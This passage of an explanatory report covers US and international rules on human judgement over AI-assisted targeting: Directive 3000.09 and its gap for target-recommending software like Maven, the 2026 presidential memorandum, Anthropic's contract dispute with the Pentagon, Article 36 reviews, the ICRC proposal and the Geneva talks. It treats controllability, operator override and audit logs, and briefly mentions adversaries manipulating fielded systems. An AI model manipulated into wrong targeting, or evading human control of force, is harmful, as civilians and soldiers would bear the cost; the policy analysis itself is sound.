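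*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to respond to grave civilian harm by pausing, commissioning an independent audit and accounting publicly for what happened. It reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

After a mistake like Minab, the military could suspend only attacks on fixed targets whose entries are as old as the one that failed, and allow each attack once someone has compared the target with a recent image. Attacks on moving targets and recently verified sites would continue. This rule would be easier to follow than suspending every strike that involved Maven, which would have stopped nearly the whole campaign. No commander would accept that in the first week of a war.

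The pause would also be quick to arrange if the reports about the warnings are correct. The Pentagon's system already flagged out-of-date intelligence, so CENTCOM could presumably have listed every remaining target with the same warning the day after the strike.

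## Rules on human judgement over the use of force

Neither US policy nor international law requires a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon tries to keep people involved through an internal directive, the AI company Anthropic tried to do so through its contract terms, and dozens of governments want a treaty. All three efforts focus on weapons that choose their own targets, so they do little about software such as Lavender and Maven, which proposes targets for a person to approve.

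### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in one valley during the next hour. The commander has exercised judgement in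 this sense without choosing any particular radar. Roorda similarly argues that proper planning can be enough.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile sent against a particular tank column that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if it is set to find and attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

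### Senior review, tests and exemptions

Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

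The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show what the system is doing and provide a clear way to switch functions off. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

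Testing has to be realistic, which includes enemies who try to fool the weapon. This duty also applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to some autonomous ones that don't need senior approval:

| Weapon or software | Senior approval | Rules on testing and human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised system that defends a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles | No | Yes |
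| Supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | No | Yes |
| Autonomous system that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No | Yes |
| Weapon that highlights possible targets for its operator to choose from | No | Yes |
| Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones | No | No |
| Stand-alone software that recommends targets | No | No |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points to a larger gap. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to law enforcement or to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

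Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, added that the directive doesn't cover early research and field experiments.

A review procedure can still stop a bad weapon if the reviewers are willing to refuse it, but outsiders can't tell whether they have ever refused one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Congress has since required the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029,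 and to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Why software that recommends targets falls outside

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that ranks buildings and sends the list to an officer doesn't fire anything, so it generally doesn't need the directive's tests or approvals. If engineers build the same function into an armed drone, the drone has to meet the directive's standards for testing and controls, but it doesn't need senior review as long as the operator selects the targets.

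This makes sense if the operator's selection is a real safeguard, which it may not be if the operator spends 20 seconds on each name, as one officer said he did with Lavender. The directive's tests also cover the weapon, not the target file. A missile works as designed if it hits the building its operator selected, even if that building is a school, as at Minab.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software used in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it could also require three of the department's most senior officials to review mapping tools and message systems. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets. The Pentagon could then test the software together with its users by adding outdated or civilian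 sites to a practice target list and counting how many of those sites the officers approve.

The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security reported in July 2026 that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them. The directive allows this because its exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous use, but for some weapons an order may be the only thing preventing it.

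### The update due in September 2026

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

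The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action when needed. It doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person who watches a screen and stops the weapon after it hits the wrong building might meet the definition of controllable, though the correction would come too late for the people inside.

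Keeping the older phrase therefore matters, although it is vague. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been a central part of the US position in UN talks, and that removing it in 2023 would have been very significant.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. He also warned that enemies might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that other countries could respond by restricting US access to their bases and airspace. His question about recommendations is a good one because the 2023 directive barely covers them.

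An annual review seems sensible for technology that changes this fast. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive by itself, so the directive offers little protection if the Pentagon wants fewer limits. A statute would be harder to change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a step toward one, although the panel's approval doesn't make the rules law.

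### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected both limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

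The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's actions against the company as unprecedented and coercive. The Pentagon made two parallel designations under different laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them.

In August, a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reports in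 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Who should set the limits

The government bases its case on the chain of command. Commanders answer to a president whom voters can remove, but Anthropic is unelected. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. It would also be hard to manage ten suppliers that each had their own rules.

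Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and he did not rule out such weapons in the future. A supplier knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not. Permitting "any lawful use" adds no protection beyond the law, and US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

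The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could secretly alter a model or switch it off. It is weaker against one that states its limits before signing a contract, because the Pentagon can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. But even that supplier may need the kind of influence over the model that the government considers dangerous, because a limit means little if the supplier can't detect violations and respond to them. One solution would be an outside inspector who monitors compliance and reports violations to Congress but can't interrupt the system.

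Even if Anthropic wins, a contract is a limited way to control weapons, because it covers only one company's models and a competitor can offer the Pentagon the same service without the restrictions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would also have allowed the military to use Claude in Maven, because a person approves those targets.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

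A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The reviewer then considers how the armed forces expect to use the weapon. A drone that recognises warships might pass review for use on the open sea but not in a harbour full of ferries.

Autonomous weapons make this work harder. A reviewer assessing a rifle can leave it to the soldier to tell fighters from civilians. If the weapon makes that distinction itself, the reviewer needs test results that show how often it is wrong and in which surroundings. Those results may stop being valid when engineers update the software or the enemy starts using different vehicles.

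Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons comply with existing law. It doesn't require human control, so a reviewer can't reject a weapon merely because no person approves its targets. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, and few states are known to have a regular review procedure.

The treaty's wording has an advantage over the US directive's because "means or method of warfare" could cover software that recommends targets, even if the software isn't a weapon. The treaty doesn't settle whether it does, but a government could decide to review such software anyway.

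### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed new binding rules since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit those that target people. For all others, it wants four kinds of limits:

- The weapon may attack only certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature.
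- It may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale.
- It may operate only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present.
- People must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

The proposed ban on targeting people has practical as well as moral grounds. A tank is a military object whatever its crew intend, but whether soldiers may attack a person can depend on whether that person is fighting, surrendering or too badly wounded to do either. Sensors can easily confuse these situations, and the person may have only a few seconds to make their intentions clear.

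An invented example shows what the limit on area can achieve. Suppose a drone hunts for missile launchers in a region with two civilian lorries per square kilometre, and it mistakes 1% of the lorries it sees for launchers. If it searches 100 square kilometres, it sees 200 lorries, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the commander limits it to ten square kilometres, it encounters 20 lorries and the chance falls to about 18%. The calculation assumes that the software's errors are independent from one lorry to the next. If the software always mistakes one common model for a launcher, the risk could stay high even in a small area. This is a reason to combine the area limit with a ban on use near civilians.

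### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2017 the talks moved to a formal group of government experts. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

Doubts about a treaty were public by September 2026, before the review conference in November, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether countries could agree on rules. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act at once.

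The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 128 member states instead told the expert group to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They and most other participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, may slightly overstate the agreement, because Jurist describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Far fewer states, about 30 according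 to the Congressional Research Service, want an outright ban.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It has argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Its officials have said the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. It also wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

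Swiss Ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". His description is partly fair, because the expert group's previous mandate was only to produce elements of an instrument. Leaving the legal form open also keeps the United States and Russia in the negotiations, but it lets them weaken the text for two years and then refuse to make it binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

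Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in a forum without the consensus rule, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. It could still stop dozens of other armed forces from buying these weapons, which would matter if small autonomous drones became cheap.

### Whether the rule is too vague

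Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised US directive for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version. The term "meaningful human control" is also ambiguous, because two governments could both promise it while one requires an operator to study each target for an hour and the other requires only a click.

A vaguely worded rule can still be useful. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and military lawyers apply that standard in real cases. But it is better to write rules that somebody can check. "No attacks on people" and "no more than one hour in this area" are much clearer than "meaningful". A rule on approving targets could likewise require that the approver has seen recent evidence about the target and has the authority to reject it.

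### Whether human control slows defence

Requiring separate approval for every interception could get a ship's crew killed. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches the ship about 67 seconds after the crew detects it 20 kilometres away. If ten missiles arrive together and a person needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take 100 seconds.

A rule requiring human control doesn't have to require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 exempts human-supervised systems that defend against sudden or massed attacks from senior review, and the ICRC's proposal would allow weapons that target objects, within limits. In both cases, a person can decide when to activate the system, define what it may shoot at and stop it if something goes wrong. The danger to civilians is easier to control at sea, where the crew can check for airliners before turning the system on.

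Jamming is a harder problem for supporters of human control, because an operator can't approve an attack once the enemy has cut the drone's radio link. The drone could still attack a target the operator had already selected, or return without attacking. Under a strict rule, some attacks on legitimate targets would fail, and an enemy that ignored the rule would have an advantage. Whether that disadvantage is acceptable depends on the target. An army could reasonably allow a jammed drone to attack a warship far from civilian traffic but forbid it to choose among vehicles in a town.

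The US argument about accuracy has some support, since a hurried reviewer can overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones. But a reviewer who can only cancel strikes can't add a wrongly chosen building to the list. Their mistakes let military targets escape, which may get soldiers killed. Military planners would have to weigh that harm against the civilians spared by correct cancellations, instead of just counting errors. Accurate strikes also don't require a machine to choose the targets, because a weapon can steer itself precisely to a target that a person selected.

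### Whether anyone can verify it

The difficulty of verifying compliance is the strongest of the three objections. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Governments are also unlikely to show rivals their targeting code. A treaty that depended on inspecting software before a war would probably fail.

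Some limits are easier to check than others. Inspectors could examine a weapon's sensors, range and maximum flying time more easily than its code, and investigators could often tell from a strike whether the weapon hit a vehicle or a person on foot. To make the human decision easier to check, armed forces could keep tamper-evident logs of who selected each target, when, and what evidence they saw. Investigators couldn't tell from a log whether an officer had thought carefully, but they could see if the officer had approved 60 targets in 20 minutes.

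The logs would help only if somebody outside the command could read them. A country at war won't hand them to its enemy, and the Pentagon hasn't published its report on Minab. Parliamentary committees and military courts are more realistic readers. They could enforce a treaty's rules on their own armed forces without foreign inspection, but that would do little to reassure a country whose rival has a parliament and courts that do what the government tells them.
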